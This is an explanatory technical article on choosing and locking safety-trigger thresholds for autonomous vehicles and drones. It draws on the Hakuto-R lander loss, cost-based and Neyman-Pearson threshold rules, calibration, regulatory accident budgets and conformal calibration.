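# Choosing and locking safety thresholds for autonomous systems deployed in novel conditions

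## What a safety threshold does and why it is hard to set in advance

Drones, planetary landers, satellites and driverless cars use safety triggers, which are rules that start a protective action when a measured quantity passes a set value, called the threshold. A driverless car may pull over when its estimate of its position becomes too uncertain, and a satellite may move aside when the computed chance of a collision gets too high. Engineers usually set the threshold long before the vehicle meets the conditions in which the trigger has to work, so they rely on past data, simulation and assumptions about those conditions. If the assumptions are wrong, the trigger may fail to fire when there is danger, or it may fire when nothing is wrong, which can be just as destructive.

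### The loss of Hakuto-R Mission 1

On 26 April 2023, Japanese time, the Hakuto-R Mission 1 lander of the Tokyo company ispace began its descent from about 100 km above the Moon. Its computer kept a running estimate of altitude based on accelerations measured by an inertial unit, while a laser rangefinder measured the distance to the ground directly. According to SpaceNews, which covered the company's briefing a month later, the two agreed until the lander crossed the rim, about 3 km high, of Atlas Crater, where it was due to land. The change in terrain made the rangefinder's reading jump, and it then differed from the estimate by more than the software allowed. According to ispace (2023), the software classed the jump as a sensor fault and blocked the rangefinder's data from then on.

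The rangefinder's reading was correct. The lander slowed to under 1 m/s in an upright position, as planned, but it was still about 5 km above the surface when its onboard altitude estimate was zero. It kept descending slowly until it ran out of fuel, then fell freely and hit the surface at more than 100 m/s.

Ryo Ujiie, ispace's chief technology officer, said the company deliberately chose the filter "to make our control system more robust against a sensor hardware failure". Filters like it are ordinary engineering practice. Carpenter and D'Souza (2025), in *Navigation Filter Best Practices*, a NASA handbook, describe rejecting outlying measurements as essential in the extended Kalman filter, a standard method for combining a predicted position with new sensor readings. A single outlier can push the estimate outside the range where the method's approximations hold. To test a reading, the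 filter squares the difference between the measured and predicted values, then divides by the variance expected from prediction error and sensor noise together. It drops the reading if the result exceeds a limit taken from the chi-squared distribution.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the software is set to assume a typical combined error of 100 m. A jump of 3,000 m is thirty times that and scores 900, against a limit of 9 that a healthy sensor would exceed about three times in a thousand. If the designers had allowed for a typical error of 1,000 m, the same jump would have scored 9. Whether the software rejects a reading therefore depends heavily on the uncertainty it calculates for its own estimate, and Carpenter and D’Souza describe filters that begin rejecting measurements because this calculated uncertainty has become too low. Accurate readings can also fail this kind of test because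 they arrive late. *Kalman Filtering with Uncertain and Asynchronous Measurement Epochs* describes this problem in fast-moving vehicles, especially with camera systems.

The landing software did not account for a cliff on the approach path to Atlas. ispace had first planned to land in Lacus Somniorum, a basaltic plain with few craters, and changed the site after the critical design review of February 2021, when the project settled its detailed design. Mehta, in *Moon Monday #129*, says ispace chose Atlas only a month before the December 2022 launch and had tested the descent to the plain extensively. AP (2023) reported Ujiie as saying that the advance simulations did not include the new site's terrain. In its written statement, the company said only that they did not adequately cover the environment along the route. The American firm Draper had developed the software, but ispace accepted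 the blame and traced the fault to the requirements it had given Draper. The limit may have been sensible for the plain, which was the site used in most of the tests behind it.

### Score, threshold, fallback and the two errors

A safety trigger has three parts. The score is the number the trigger is based on, which on the lander was the gap between measured and estimated altitude. The threshold is the value of the score at which the trigger fires. The fallback is the protective action that follows, which on the lander was to ignore the rangefinder and fly on the inertial estimate alone.

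The fallback needs attention as well as the threshold, because it may not be safe. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robot safety, argues that no response is safe everywhere, since a robot that stops suddenly while balancing or bearing a load may cause harm. Discarding a sensor is harmless as long as a good substitute exists, but over Atlas the substitute was wrong by about 5 km.

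The trigger can raise a false alarm, firing when it would have been safe to continue, or miss a hazard, failing to fire when it is unsafe to continue. A false alarm can do more than waste time, as Mission 1 lost its spacecraft to one. The designers were still guarding against a real hazard, because rangefinders on landers do fail. ispace's second lander crashed on 6 June 2025, and ispace (2025) traced that loss to the hardware of the laser rangefinder, which produced valid measurements too late for the lander to brake. A rejection filter would not have helped with late readings, but a design that trusted Mission 1's rangefinder unconditionally would have carried its own risk.

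The same structure applies to a drone that reaches an unsurveyed landing site. It can land there or divert to a site it knows, which takes more time and battery. Its computer turns camera and altimeter data into a score, and the drone diverts when the score passes the threshold. A false alarm sends it away from safe ground, and a missed hazard lets it land on a slope or in soft mud and tip over. Setting the threshold requires numerical estimates of how bad each error is.

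### What happens when the threshold moves

Lowering a threshold makes the trigger fire more often, which catches more hazards but also raises more false alarms. *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* (Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund, 2023) measured this tradeoff in image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles. It tested how well each could flag pictures from other collections as unfamiliar. The figures below are for the ODIN detector at two threshold settings. Unfamiliar pictures stand in for hazards here, which is a simplification.

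| Threshold | Familiar pictures flagged (false alarms) | Missed: assorted objects (TinyImageNet) | Missed: scenes (LSUN) | Missed: house numbers (SVHN) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher, set to flag 5% of familiar pictures | 5.0% | 4.3% | 11.4% | 50.9% |
| Lower, tuned on a further collection (CIFAR-100) | 19.6% | 0.5% | 1.9% | 17.0% |

Down the columns, the lower threshold cuts misses by two thirds or more and roughly quadruples false alarms. The differences across the rows are more troubling, because the same threshold misses about one picture in 23 from one collection and half the pictures from another. The false-alarm rate does not vary this way because it depends only on familiar pictures, which the designer has plenty of. A second detector in the same study, also set to 5% false alarms, did worse on a different collection, missing 14% of the assorted objects but only 5% of the house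 numbers. Thresholds are hard to set in advance in large part because the designer can measure false alarms before deployment, but the rate of missed hazards depends on what kind of novelty the system encounters.

### Why good separation does not supply a threshold

Research papers mostly compare detectors by the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, or AUROC, which doesn't require choosing a threshold. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) gives the usual definitions for robots. The true-positive rate is the fraction of hazards that the detector catches, and the false-positive rate is the fraction of safe cases that trigger a false alarm. The ROC curve plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate at every threshold. The AUROC equals the probability that a randomly chosen hazard gets a higher score than a randomly chosen safe case. A value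 of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 means the score is no better than chance.

The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) averages over all thresholds, so it doesn't show which one to use. It also depends only on the ranking of cases. Adding 100 to every score leaves the AUROC unchanged but makes any threshold already chosen useless. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues, who call threshold selection "a safety-critical design choice", illustrate the problem with imaginary detectors that all have a perfect AUROC. One leaves a wide gap between the scores of familiar and unfamiliar cases, so a designer could put the threshold almost anywhere in the gap. Another leaves hardly any gap, so a small error in setting the threshold would ruin the detector's performance. A perfect AUROC guarantees only that at least one threshold separates the test data without error.

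A detector with a higher AUROC can still raise the alarm later if its threshold is set too high. In *OOD-RL-Bench*, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) fitted eight detectors to thirty normal flights of a simple lunar lander simulation, then introduced nine kinds of fault at step 166 of flights lasting up to 500 steps. The detector with the best average AUROC, 0.874, used a set of learned models to predict the lander's next state and scored the prediction error. It took on average 272 of the 334 remaining steps to fire, counting flights in which it never fired as 334. It was slow because its threshold was the highest score seen in a held-out sample of normal flight. Faulty flights scored higher than normal ones at the same moment, but still below the threshold. A detector that summarised recent readings over a moving window had a slightly lower AUROC, 0.839, but fired after 49 steps on average.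 Its threshold was set by a different rule, a high percentile of the normal scores, so the difference in speed is partly due to how the thresholds were set.

A threshold can also produce too many false alarms. *Benchmark AUC Is Not Deployable Reliability* (2026) reports a median of about 31,931 false alarms an hour when detectors for surveillance video were set to catch 90% of anomalous frames, on footage that runs at 36,000 frames an hour. Many of these tests moved a detector to footage from another collection, where it did no better than chance, but tests within a single collection still gave 26,406 false alarms an hour. Part of the problem is the base rate, which is the share of a system's decisions that involve a hazard. The AUROC doesn't reflect the base rate, because each of the two rates behind the ROC curve is calculated from hazards alone or from safe cases alone. But at a given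 threshold, the rarer hazards are, the larger the share of alarms that turn out to be false for the person answering them.

A usable requirement specifies an operating point. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) recommend that developers specify a false-positive rate at a stated true-positive rate. They consider "a robust OOD detector" too vague a requirement to build to (OOD, or out-of-distribution, means unlike the training data).

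### What the score measures

The most convenient score is an estimated probability of harm. If the drone's computer estimates a one-in-fifty chance of a damaging touchdown, the designer can weigh that directly against the drawbacks of diverting. But the estimates have to be accurate, meaning that about one in fifty of the touchdowns given that score should be damaging. Checking this takes many landings, including some damaging ones.

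Many detectors measure unfamiliarity instead. Mahalanobis distance, which also underlies the navigation filter's test, measures how far a reading lies from the average of past data, allowing for how much each quantity normally varies and how the quantities vary together. Ensemble disagreement measures the spread among the predictions of several models trained on resampled versions of the same data, which tend to diverge where data were thin. Mittag and colleagues caution that disagreement is not by itself a calibrated probability. Something unfamiliar to the software can also be harmless, as the drop behind the rim of Atlas was in itself. And a model can err well inside the conditions it was built for, as Hodge and colleagues point out, wherever training left a gap in what it learned. To use a threshold on unfamiliarity, somebody therefore has to establish, from data or judgement, how unfamiliarity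 relates to harm.

A score can also accumulate evidence over time. The classic method is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM. At each step the computer adds the new reading to a running total, subtracts the normal reading and a small allowance, and resets the total to zero if it has gone negative. Suppose the normal reading is 1 and the allowance is 0.5. A fault that raises every reading to 2 adds 0.5 per step and reaches a threshold of 5 after ten steps. A single stray reading of 4 adds 2.5, and the next five normal readings bring the total back to zero. The threshold therefore also affects how long the system waits before responding, and the hazard may grow during that time. In the lander tests, CUSUM ranked faulty against normal flight no better than chance on average (0.495). It was not the best method even on gradual drift, although it should suit slow, lasting changes. Twenty flights per fault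 in one simple simulator are too little evidence to dismiss the method, but they are enough to show that even a well-regarded score needs to be tested.

### Three ways for conditions to be new

Sometimes a known quantity takes a new value. For example, Hodge and colleagues describe rain or fog exceeding the maximum that designers anticipated. Because designers know which quantity may change, they can prepare for much of this by simulating a wider range of values. Small departures are harder to detect. When Mittag and colleagues distorted a simulated lander's motion by growing amounts, the AUROC of the prediction-error detector rose from 0.608 at the mildest setting to 0.927 at the strongest. ispace's loss over Atlas is another case of a known quantity taking a new value. The Moon was known to have crater rims, and ispace's simulations used real terrain data, as Mehta notes, but the data came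 from a different place.

Ordinary values can also occur in a combination that nobody has seen. A drone may have flown in gusts, in low sun and over wet ground, but never in all three at once. Mittag and colleagues imitated this by shuffling some of the lander's readings in time, so that each value was familiar but the combination was not. Separate limits on each reading would miss such a case. The moving-window detector caught it almost perfectly, at 0.999, but this result is probably inflated because shuffled readings jump around in a way that real weather and light may not. Ten factors with five levels each make nearly ten million combinations, too many for any test campaign to cover.

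Nobody lists other factors in advance, such as a pedestrian who does something unexpected or a new type of obstacle in a warehouse. A simulator has no setting for them, and the designer cannot compute their miss rate. The designer can rely only on some margin in the threshold, a fallback that works whatever the cause, and a general unfamiliarity score, which may not respond.

A threshold is therefore meaningful only together with its declared conditions, the range of environments and parameter values for which its makers vouch for it. Safety engineers write these conditions into the operational design domain. Hodge and colleagues warn that safety guarantees no longer hold outside this domain and that a system may have difficulty detecting when it has left. They also list deliberate changes of domain as a cause of problems, such as importing a car designed for American roads to Britain. Retargeting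 a lander from a plain to a crater is much the same kind of change.

### The order of work

To set a threshold, the designer first decides how bad a false alarm is compared with a missed hazard, because without that comparison there is no basis for preferring one trade-off to another. Labelled cases are then used to relate the raw score to the frequency of harm. If evidence arrives over many readings, the designer decides how much of it to wait for, and then how much worse than the best estimate to assume the conditions are. The next step is to check whether the fallback, such as a spare landing site or a person on call, can handle the number of alarms the threshold will produce. Simulation over a range of conditions shows where the resulting decisions go wrong, and the designer may have to return to an earlier step. Finally, the team locks the threshold before seeing the results it will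 be used to judge, and records which changes, such as a new landing site, require new tests.

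## Deriving the threshold from the costs of the two errors

If the score is an estimated probability of harm, and someone has specified how bad a false alarm is compared with a missed hazard, the threshold can be calculated with simple arithmetic. Most of the difficulty is in getting the inputs right, because people disagree about how bad each error is and the estimated probabilities are often wrong.

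### The expected-loss rule

Let F be the cost of a false alarm, M the cost of a missed hazard, and p the probability that going on is unsafe, given what the sensors have measured. Suppose for now that correct decisions cost nothing. If the trigger fires, it is wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected loss is (1 − p)F. If it stays silent, the expected loss is pM. Firing is better when

pM > (1 − p)F.

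Adding pF to both sides gives p(F + M) > F, so the trigger should fire when

p > F / (F + M).

If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is one half. *Classifier Calibration* (2021), a survey, gives an example in which false alarms are four times as bad as misses, so the threshold is 4/5. For safety triggers, misses are usually the worse error. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the trigger should fire once the probability that the site is unsafe reaches 1/1,001, or about 0.1%, even though the site is then almost certainly fine. Similarly, *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001), which is widely cited for this formula, notes that a bank can be right to refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate.

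The threshold depends only on the ratio of the costs. Elkan points out that multiplying every cost by the same positive number does not change any decision, and that costs need not be measured in money. A designer can therefore ask the operators how many needless diversions they would accept to prevent one damaging landing.

### What the fallback costs

The formula assigns no cost to a correct alarm, but there usually is one. A drone that diverts from a bog uses as much battery as one that diverts from firm ground. The diversion may also prevent only part of the harm. A second version of the rule accounts for both with three quantities. C is the cost of the fallback whenever the trigger fires, L is the loss if the drone meets the hazard unprotected, and e is the share of that loss that the fallback prevents.

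| | Site is safe | Site is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Land | 0 | L |
| Divert | C | C + (1 − e)L |

Landing has an expected loss of pL, and diverting has an expected loss of C + p(1 − e)L. Diverting is better when peL > C, which gives

p > C / (eL).

With C = 1, L = 1,000 and a fallback that prevents all the loss, the threshold is 0.1%. If the fallback prevents only half the loss, the threshold doubles to 0.2%, because each diversion achieves less.

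The two formulas agree if their conventions aren't mixed. F is the extra cost of firing when the site is safe, which is C. M is what firing would have saved when the site is unsafe, which is eL − C. Substituting these into F/(F + M) gives C/(eL). The usual mistake is to use the full loss L for M. This barely changes the drone's threshold, from 1/1,000 to 1/1,001, but with C = 1 and L = 3 it lowers the threshold from 1/3 to 1/4. Elkan found the same kind of mistake in a published dataset on German bank loans. Its cost table lists a cost to the bank of 1 for refusing a good customer and 0 for refusing a bad one, although refusing either leaves the bank with the same money.

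If the fallback is itself dangerous, C should include its risk. For example, if one diversion in 200 ends with a flat battery and a loss of 1,000 units, that adds 5 units to C and raises the threshold from 0.1% to 0.6%. Once C reaches eL, the threshold reaches 1, so the trigger should never fire and the designer needs a different fallback.

On Hakuto-R Mission 1, trusting a broken rangefinder or discarding a working one could each have destroyed the lander. If the two errors were about equally bad, the rule puts the threshold near one half, so the software should have discarded the rangefinder only if it was more likely broken than working. The usual chi-squared limit in a navigation filter doesn't account for how bad either error would be or how often rangefinders fail.

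The cost of the fallback can change during a mission. Boutilier (2000), in *Approximately Optimal Monitoring of Plan Preconditions*, compares the expected value of continuing a plan, given the current probability that something it depends on has failed, with the value of the best alternative still open. In his example, a driver who learns early about a blocked road has a good detour, but one already in the jam does not. He assumes that the chosen alternative can always be carried out, but a drone with a nearly empty battery may not be able to divert. Diverting carries little risk early in the flight but becomes dangerous as the battery drains, so the threshold should rise. *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) likewise notes that when costs vary from case to case, each case needs its own threshold. The team would fix the formula before the flight and let the computer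 calculate the threshold during it.

### The drone's base case

Suppose a needless diversion costs 1 unit, landing on unsafe ground costs 1,000, and one site in 1,000 is unsafe. The drone gives each site a score that has not yet been converted to a probability. The scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, around a mean of 0 for safe sites and 3 for unsafe ones.

To get from the score to a probability, start with the odds before any measurement, which are 1 to 999 that the site is unsafe. Then multiply by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often a score of x occurs at unsafe sites than at safe ones. For these two curves the ratio is exp(3x − 4.5). A probability threshold of F/(F + M) is the same as odds of F/M, here 1 to 1,000, so the drone should divert when

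(1/999) × exp(3x − 4.5) > 1/1,000.

Solving for x gives 1.4997, or about 1.5. The threshold falls midway between the two means because safe sites are 999 times as common and misses are 1,000 times as costly, so the two ratios almost cancel.

A safe site triggers a diversion if its score is more than 1.5 standard deviations above the safe mean, which happens for 6.7% of safe sites. An unsafe site goes undetected if its score is more than 1.5 standard deviations below the unsafe mean, which happens for 6.7% of unsafe sites. The table compares this threshold with others.

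| Score threshold | Safe sites diverted from | Unsafe sites landed on | Average loss per landing decision | Diversions that were warranted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 15.9% | 2.3% | 0.18 | 0.6% |
| 1.5 | 6.7% | 6.7% | 0.13 | 1.4% |
| 2.0 | 2.3% | 15.9% | 0.18 | 3.6% |
| 3.0 | 0.1% | 50.0% | 0.50 | 27% |

The last column depends heavily on the base rate. Out of a million sites, 1,000 are unsafe, and the drone diverts from about 933 of them. The other 999,000 are safe, and it diverts from 6.7% of those, or about 66,700. So only about 933 of some 67,700 diversions, or 1.4%, are warranted. If the designer tested the same detector at the same threshold on equal numbers of safe and unsafe sites, 93% of the diversions would be warranted.

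Only about 1.4% of the drone's diversions are warranted, which is right given these costs. The drone makes about 72 needless diversions for each warranted one, and the operator said that preventing a damaging landing is worth 1,000 needless diversions. Raising the threshold to 3 would make a much larger share of diversions warranted but nearly quadruple the average loss. This calculation doesn't consider whether the people and spare sites can cope with 67,700 diversions. If unsafe sites are more common than one in 1,000, the best threshold is lower.

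The cost ratio does not have to be exact. If the operator sets M to 2,000 when the correct value is 1,000, the threshold drops by only 0.23 and the average loss rises by about 8%. A tenfold mistake is serious because it raises the loss by about 80%. The small effect of a twofold mistake is a fair reason to estimate the costs of the two errors, even roughly.

### Chow's rule and calibrated probabilities

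Machine learning has a version of this rule for classifiers that can decline to answer, which Chow set out in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). If a wrong answer costs 1 and a refusal costs c, the classifier should refuse when the probability that its best answer is wrong exceeds c. This is C/(eL) with L and e both equal to 1, since a refusal costs the same whether or not the answer would have been right, and always prevents the error. For two classes, *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) writes the rule as a band. With c = 0.2, the classifier refuses whenever it gives each class a probability between 20% and 80%. If c is one half or more, refusing never lowers the expected cost, because the more likely of two classes is wrong at most half the time.

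Runtime monitors reject doubtful outputs of a neural network while it is operating. Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024), in *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, trace research on rejection thresholds back to Chow and object that most of it assumes the data met in use resemble the training data. Chow's basic rule also treats all errors as equally bad. If a drone's landing classifier labels short grass as gravel, the error is harmless, but labeling mud as gravel may wreck the drone. The designer of a safety trigger therefore needs the probability of harm as well as the probability of error.

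Both the cost formulas and Chow's rule need calibrated probabilities, meaning that events given a 1% chance happen about 1% of the time. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule no longer gives the best tradeoff when estimated probabilities contain errors. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) notes that good estimates are especially hard to get from deep neural networks.

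An overconfident model reports probabilities that are too close to 0 or 1. Suppose the drone's software squares the odds, so that it reports a true 1% as about 0.01%. The designer still sets the threshold at 0.1%, but the software now reports 0.1% only when the true probability is about 3%. The drone therefore lands on ground up to thirty times as risky as the designer intended. On the original score, the threshold moves from 1.5 to 2.65, and the share of unsafe sites missed rises from 6.7% to 36%. Checking the AUROC would not reveal the error, because squaring the odds leaves the ranking of sites unchanged. Elkan notes that naive Bayes classifiers, a simple and common type, also tend to rank cases correctly but give probabilities that are too extreme. He recommends finding the threshold for such a model from data.

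The make-up of the training set can cause an equally harmful error in the other direction. A model trained on equal numbers of safe and unsafe sites would give a site scoring 1.5 a 50% probability of being unsafe, when the true probability in use is 0.1%. If the designer applied the 0.1% threshold to the model's probabilities, the drone would divert from 79% of safe sites. Elkan gives a formula for converting probabilities from one base rate to another, which here means dividing the odds by 999. The formula is valid only if only the base rate has changed, so unsafe sites must still look as they did in training.

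Calibration matters most near the threshold. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) points out that a model calibrated only at the threshold would lead to the same decisions as one calibrated throughout, provided it ranks the other cases correctly. Calibration throughout lets the designer move the threshold when the costs or the base rate change. A team would need about 3,000 damage-free landings on sites the model gives a 0.1% chance of damage to be 95% confident that the true risk there is no higher.

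Perfect calibration doesn't guarantee a useful model. *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (2025) points out that calibration controls averages, not individual probabilities. In the drone's base case, software that gave every site a probability of 0.1% would be perfectly calibrated but unable to distinguish a bog from a car park.

### Capping one error and minimising the other

Many people will not put a price on an injury. Feng, Zhou and Tong (2020), in *Imbalanced classification*, call doing so "sometimes difficult or immoral", and Huang (2026), in *Tightening Control in Neyman–Pearson Linear Classification*, gives the anxiety and pain that follow wrong medical results as examples of harms that are hard to price. The designer can instead fix the highest acceptable rate for one error and then make the other error as rare as possible. The statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson developed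 this approach for testing hypotheses, and according to *Non-splitting Neyman-Pearson Classifiers* (2021), researchers began using it for classification only in this century.

Suppose the drone's operator caps missed hazards at 1%. The threshold must then be 0.67, which is 2.33 standard deviations below the unsafe mean, and the drone diverts from 25% of safe sites. A cap is easy to state and audit. It also doesn't require knowing the base rate, which is an advantage in a place where nobody has landed.

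Setting a cap on misses still implies a judgment about how much worse a miss is than a needless diversion. Li, Tong and Li (2020), in *Bridging Cost-sensitive and Neyman-Pearson Paradigms for Asymmetric Binary Classification*, explain that if the error rates are known exactly, each cap corresponds to a pair of costs that gives the same classifier. For the drone, choosing a 1% cap on misses amounts to treating a damaging landing as being as bad as about 12,000 needless diversions. If only one site in a million were unsafe, the same cap would still send the drone away from a quarter of safe sites, and the equivalent number of diversions would be about 12 million. An operator who finds that number unacceptable should not use the cap.

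A second problem is that the error rates are not known exactly. As Feng and colleagues note, the cost threshold depends only on the costs, but the threshold that meets a cap depends on the distribution of scores, which the designer has to estimate. Li and colleagues simulated what happens when designers tune a classifier until it meets a 10% cap on held-out data. They tried four methods on three kinds of artificial data, with 200 runs each, and measured the true error rate on a million further cases. The true rate never exceeded the cap in three of the twelve combinations, but in the other nine it exceeded the cap in 19.5% to 82.5% of runs, although almost every classifier had passed on the held-out data. Huang found that a widely studied fitting method misses its cap even on average, because it uses the same data to choose how to combine the measurements and where to put the threshold, which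 makes the result look better than it is. Even without that bias, a rule that meets its cap on average may still exceed it about half the time, according to *Tensor Neyman-Pearson Classification* (2025).

A stricter method sets the threshold using hazard cases that played no part in training. Li and colleagues describe a version that ranks these cases by score and picks one of the scores as the threshold, so that the chance of the miss rate exceeding its cap stays below a stated level. In its simplest form for the drone, the designer sets the threshold at the lowest score among m unsafe sites. The true miss rate exceeds a cap of α only if all m scores fall above the lowest fraction α of the distribution of unsafe-site scores, which has probability (1 − α)^m. A 1% cap with 95% confidence therefore requires 299 unsafe sites. If one site in 1,000 is unsafe, finding that many through ordinary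 flying would take about 299,000 landings. A threshold set this way would also typically divert the drone from about 43% of safe sites, compared with 25% if the designer knew the distribution.

Designers who can't collect hazard cases often cap false alarms instead, which leaves the miss rate uncontrolled, as in the image tests described earlier. *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions* (2026) tries to control both errors by letting the classifier withhold a decision, which helps only if the drone has something safe to do in the meantime.

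### Dividing down a tolerable accident rate

Regulators more often start from the number of accidents they will tolerate. The best-known example is the limit of one per billion flight hours for each catastrophic failure condition in an airliner. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the American aviation regulator, the FAA, traces this limit to British authorities' work on Concorde in the 1960s. They put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and roughly estimated that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them, which allowed one systems accident per 10 million hours. Adding up every hazard to check this total proved impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft had at most a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share, one per billion hours.

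One of the three steps was a rough estimate and another was an assumption. The FAA still uses the figure because aircraft designed with it have had an acceptable record, but it says the numbers are not accident-rate goals and that nobody should apply them without engineering judgement. The original British rules excluded from the allowance any single failure, however improbable, that could cause a catastrophe by itself.

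European drone rules take a similar approach. *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025), from the European aviation regulator EASA, sets a target of fewer than one death on the ground per million flight hours, chosen so that drones endanger bystanders no more than crewed aircraft do. It then converts the target into a maximum rate of losing control, which is stricter where a crash is more likely to kill someone. EASA's *Comment-Response Document (CRD) to Proposed MoC Light-UAS 2510-01* contains the responses to a 2024 consultation. One commenter calculated that a medium-risk operation would lose control 1,000 times for each death, and a higher-risk one only 10 times. Several others called the probability limits for the riskiest operations arbitrary and stricter than those for crewed aircraft. EASA replied that the limits follow from the target,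 which is true but doesn't settle whether the target is right.

For the illustrative drone, suppose the operator will tolerate one landing accident in 50,000 flight hours, and the drone lands twice an hour. That allows one accident in 100,000 landings. If every landing on unsafe ground ends in an accident, the accident rate per landing is the base rate multiplied by the miss rate. With one site in 1,000 unsafe, the miss rate can be at most 1%, which gives a threshold of 0.67, the same as under the 1% cap. The expected-loss threshold of 1.5 would lead to about one accident every 7,500 flight hours.

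This method is attractive because the public can understand an accident rate and use it to compare systems. But the calculated rate is proportional to the assumed base rate of unsafe sites, so if unsafe sites are ten times as common as assumed, accidents will be too. The calculation also multiplies probabilities as if they were independent, which the FAA warns may not be true in practice. Heavy rain, for instance, makes more sites unsafe and also blurs the camera, so the miss rate rises when hazards are more common. A target rate per hour also doesn't limit the total number of accidents, because a fleet that flies ten times as many hours can have ten times as many accidents and still meet the target.

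The division can also leave out accidents that the fallback causes. Suppose one diversion in 10,000 ends in a crash. At a threshold of 0.67, the drone diverts from a quarter of all sites, so diversions alone cause 2.5 accidents per 100,000 landings, against a budget of 1. Raising the threshold reduces these accidents but misses more hazards, and no threshold brings the total below about 3.5 per 100,000. To stay within the budget, the operator would need a better detector, a safer diversion or a region with fewer unsafe sites.

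## Fitting the threshold to data, and what happens when conditions change

So far the drone's designer has known the exact distribution of scores at safe and unsafe sites. Real designers work from a calibration set, which contains labelled cases that they use to fit the threshold and keep separate from the test cases. The common fitting procedures need different kinds of labelled cases and control different errors. All of them can fail when operating conditions differ from those that produced the calibration set.

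### Accepting 95% of familiar cases

Researchers who study monitors for neural networks usually set the threshold so that 95% of familiar cases pass. The designer takes the 95th percentile of the familiar cases' scores, so the rule requires no examples of hazards. This rule produced the higher threshold in the image tests by Humblot-Renaux and colleagues, where misses ranged from 4% to 51%.

For the drone, the rule gives a threshold of 1.64. The drone then diverts from 5% of safe sites and lands on 8.8% of unsafe ones. Its average loss is 0.14, which is close to the minimum of 0.13 only by coincidence, because the rule doesn't use the costs or the base rate. If one site in 100 were unsafe instead of one in 1,000, the average loss at this threshold would be nearly three times the loss at the best threshold for that base rate.

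Even a low false-alarm rate can produce frequent alarms if the system checks its score many times. Mahato and Ren (2026), in *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, recorded the internal activity of OpenVLA, a model that turns camera images and written instructions into the movements of a simulated robot arm. They trained a simple classifier to recognise the moments before a failure, and it reached an AUROC of 0.972 when a black rectangle covered part of the image. They set the threshold at the 95th percentile of scores from undisturbed runs. A warning was active in only 2.6% of steps in those runs, but the classifier still raised an average of 3.32 separate warnings per run. Some of these warnings may have been justified, since the arm failed 43 of 100 undisturbed attempts in the main experiment.

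### Optimising F1 or the g-mean

If the calibration set includes hazards, the designer can try every possible threshold and keep the one that does best on a summary measure. Both of the usual measures use recall, the share of hazards that set off an alarm. F1 combines recall with precision, the share of alarms that are warranted:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The g-mean combines recall with specificity, the share of safe cases that don't set off an alarm:

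g-mean = √(recall × specificity).

Neither formula includes the costs of the two errors. The table shows the threshold each formula gives for the drone and the resulting loss, calculated with the usual costs and one unsafe site in 1,000.

| Fitting rule | Score threshold | Safe sites diverted from | Unsafe sites landed on | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% of safe sites pass | 1.64 | 5.0% | 8.8% | 0.14 |
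| Best F1, one calibration site in 1,000 unsafe | 3.35 | 0.04% | 64% | 0.64 |
| Best F1, half the calibration sites unsafe | 1.46 | 7.3% | 6.1% | 0.13 |
| Best g-mean | 1.50 | 6.7% | 6.7% | 0.13 |

When unsafe sites are as rare in the calibration set as in use, maximizing F1 gives a threshold that lets the drone land on nearly two thirds of unsafe sites. Even a small false-alarm rate then greatly lowers precision, so F1 is highest when the drone diverts only from sites that are at least 21% likely to be unsafe. Given how much worse an unsafe landing is than an unnecessary diversion, the drone should divert at 0.1%. If the calibration set instead has equal numbers of safe and unsafe sites, maximizing F1 gives a sensible threshold, even though the drone and the places it lands haven't changed.

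The g-mean doesn't depend on the mix of hazards and safe cases, because recall is calculated only from hazards and specificity only from safe cases. It gives the lowest-cost threshold here only because the drone's cost ratio and base rate happen to cancel out. It would still give a threshold of 1.5 if a damaging landing cost ten times as much.

F1 can also go wrong in the opposite direction. If 90% of the calibration cases are hazards, a trigger that always fires has a recall of 1, a precision of 0.9 and an F1 of 0.95, which is hard for a mediocre detector to beat. Dang and colleagues saw this when fitting thresholds for image classifiers, where a hazard is a wrong answer. Thresholds fitted with plain F1 rejected every test case in 116 of 864 runs. They then repeated cases of the rarer kind until the two kinds were closer in number. On these rebalanced sets, thresholds fitted with F1 caught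 more errors than those fitted with the g-mean, but raised more false alarms. Both methods beat the 95% rule on overall performance, partly because performance was itself measured by F1 and the g-mean.

### Conformal calibration

A designer who wants to cap the miss rate can use conformal calibration, which sets the threshold at a chosen rank in the sorted calibration scores. Suppose the drone's operator will accept missing 5% of unsafe sites, and the team has scores for 199 unsafe sites. The team sets the threshold at the 10th-lowest score, and the drone diverts from any site that scores at or above it.

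This works because the next unsafe site the drone meets, if it comes from the same source as the original 199, is equally likely to take any of the 200 ranks when added to the list. The trigger misses it only if its score is below the 10th smallest of the original scores, which puts it in one of the ten lowest ranks. The probability of that is 10/200, or 5%, and tied scores can only reduce it.

With n hazards and a cap of α on the miss rate, the threshold is the score whose rank is α(n + 1) rounded down. With fewer than 19 hazards, the rank for a 5% cap is zero, so the trigger has to fire every time.

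The argument works for any distribution of scores and any detector, though a poor detector will meet the cap only by raising many false alarms. It requires exchangeability, which means that shuffling the new case in among the calibration cases would not change any probabilities. For instance, 199 video frames of one bog would not be exchangeable with the next unsafe site, because the frames resemble each other much more than they resemble that site.

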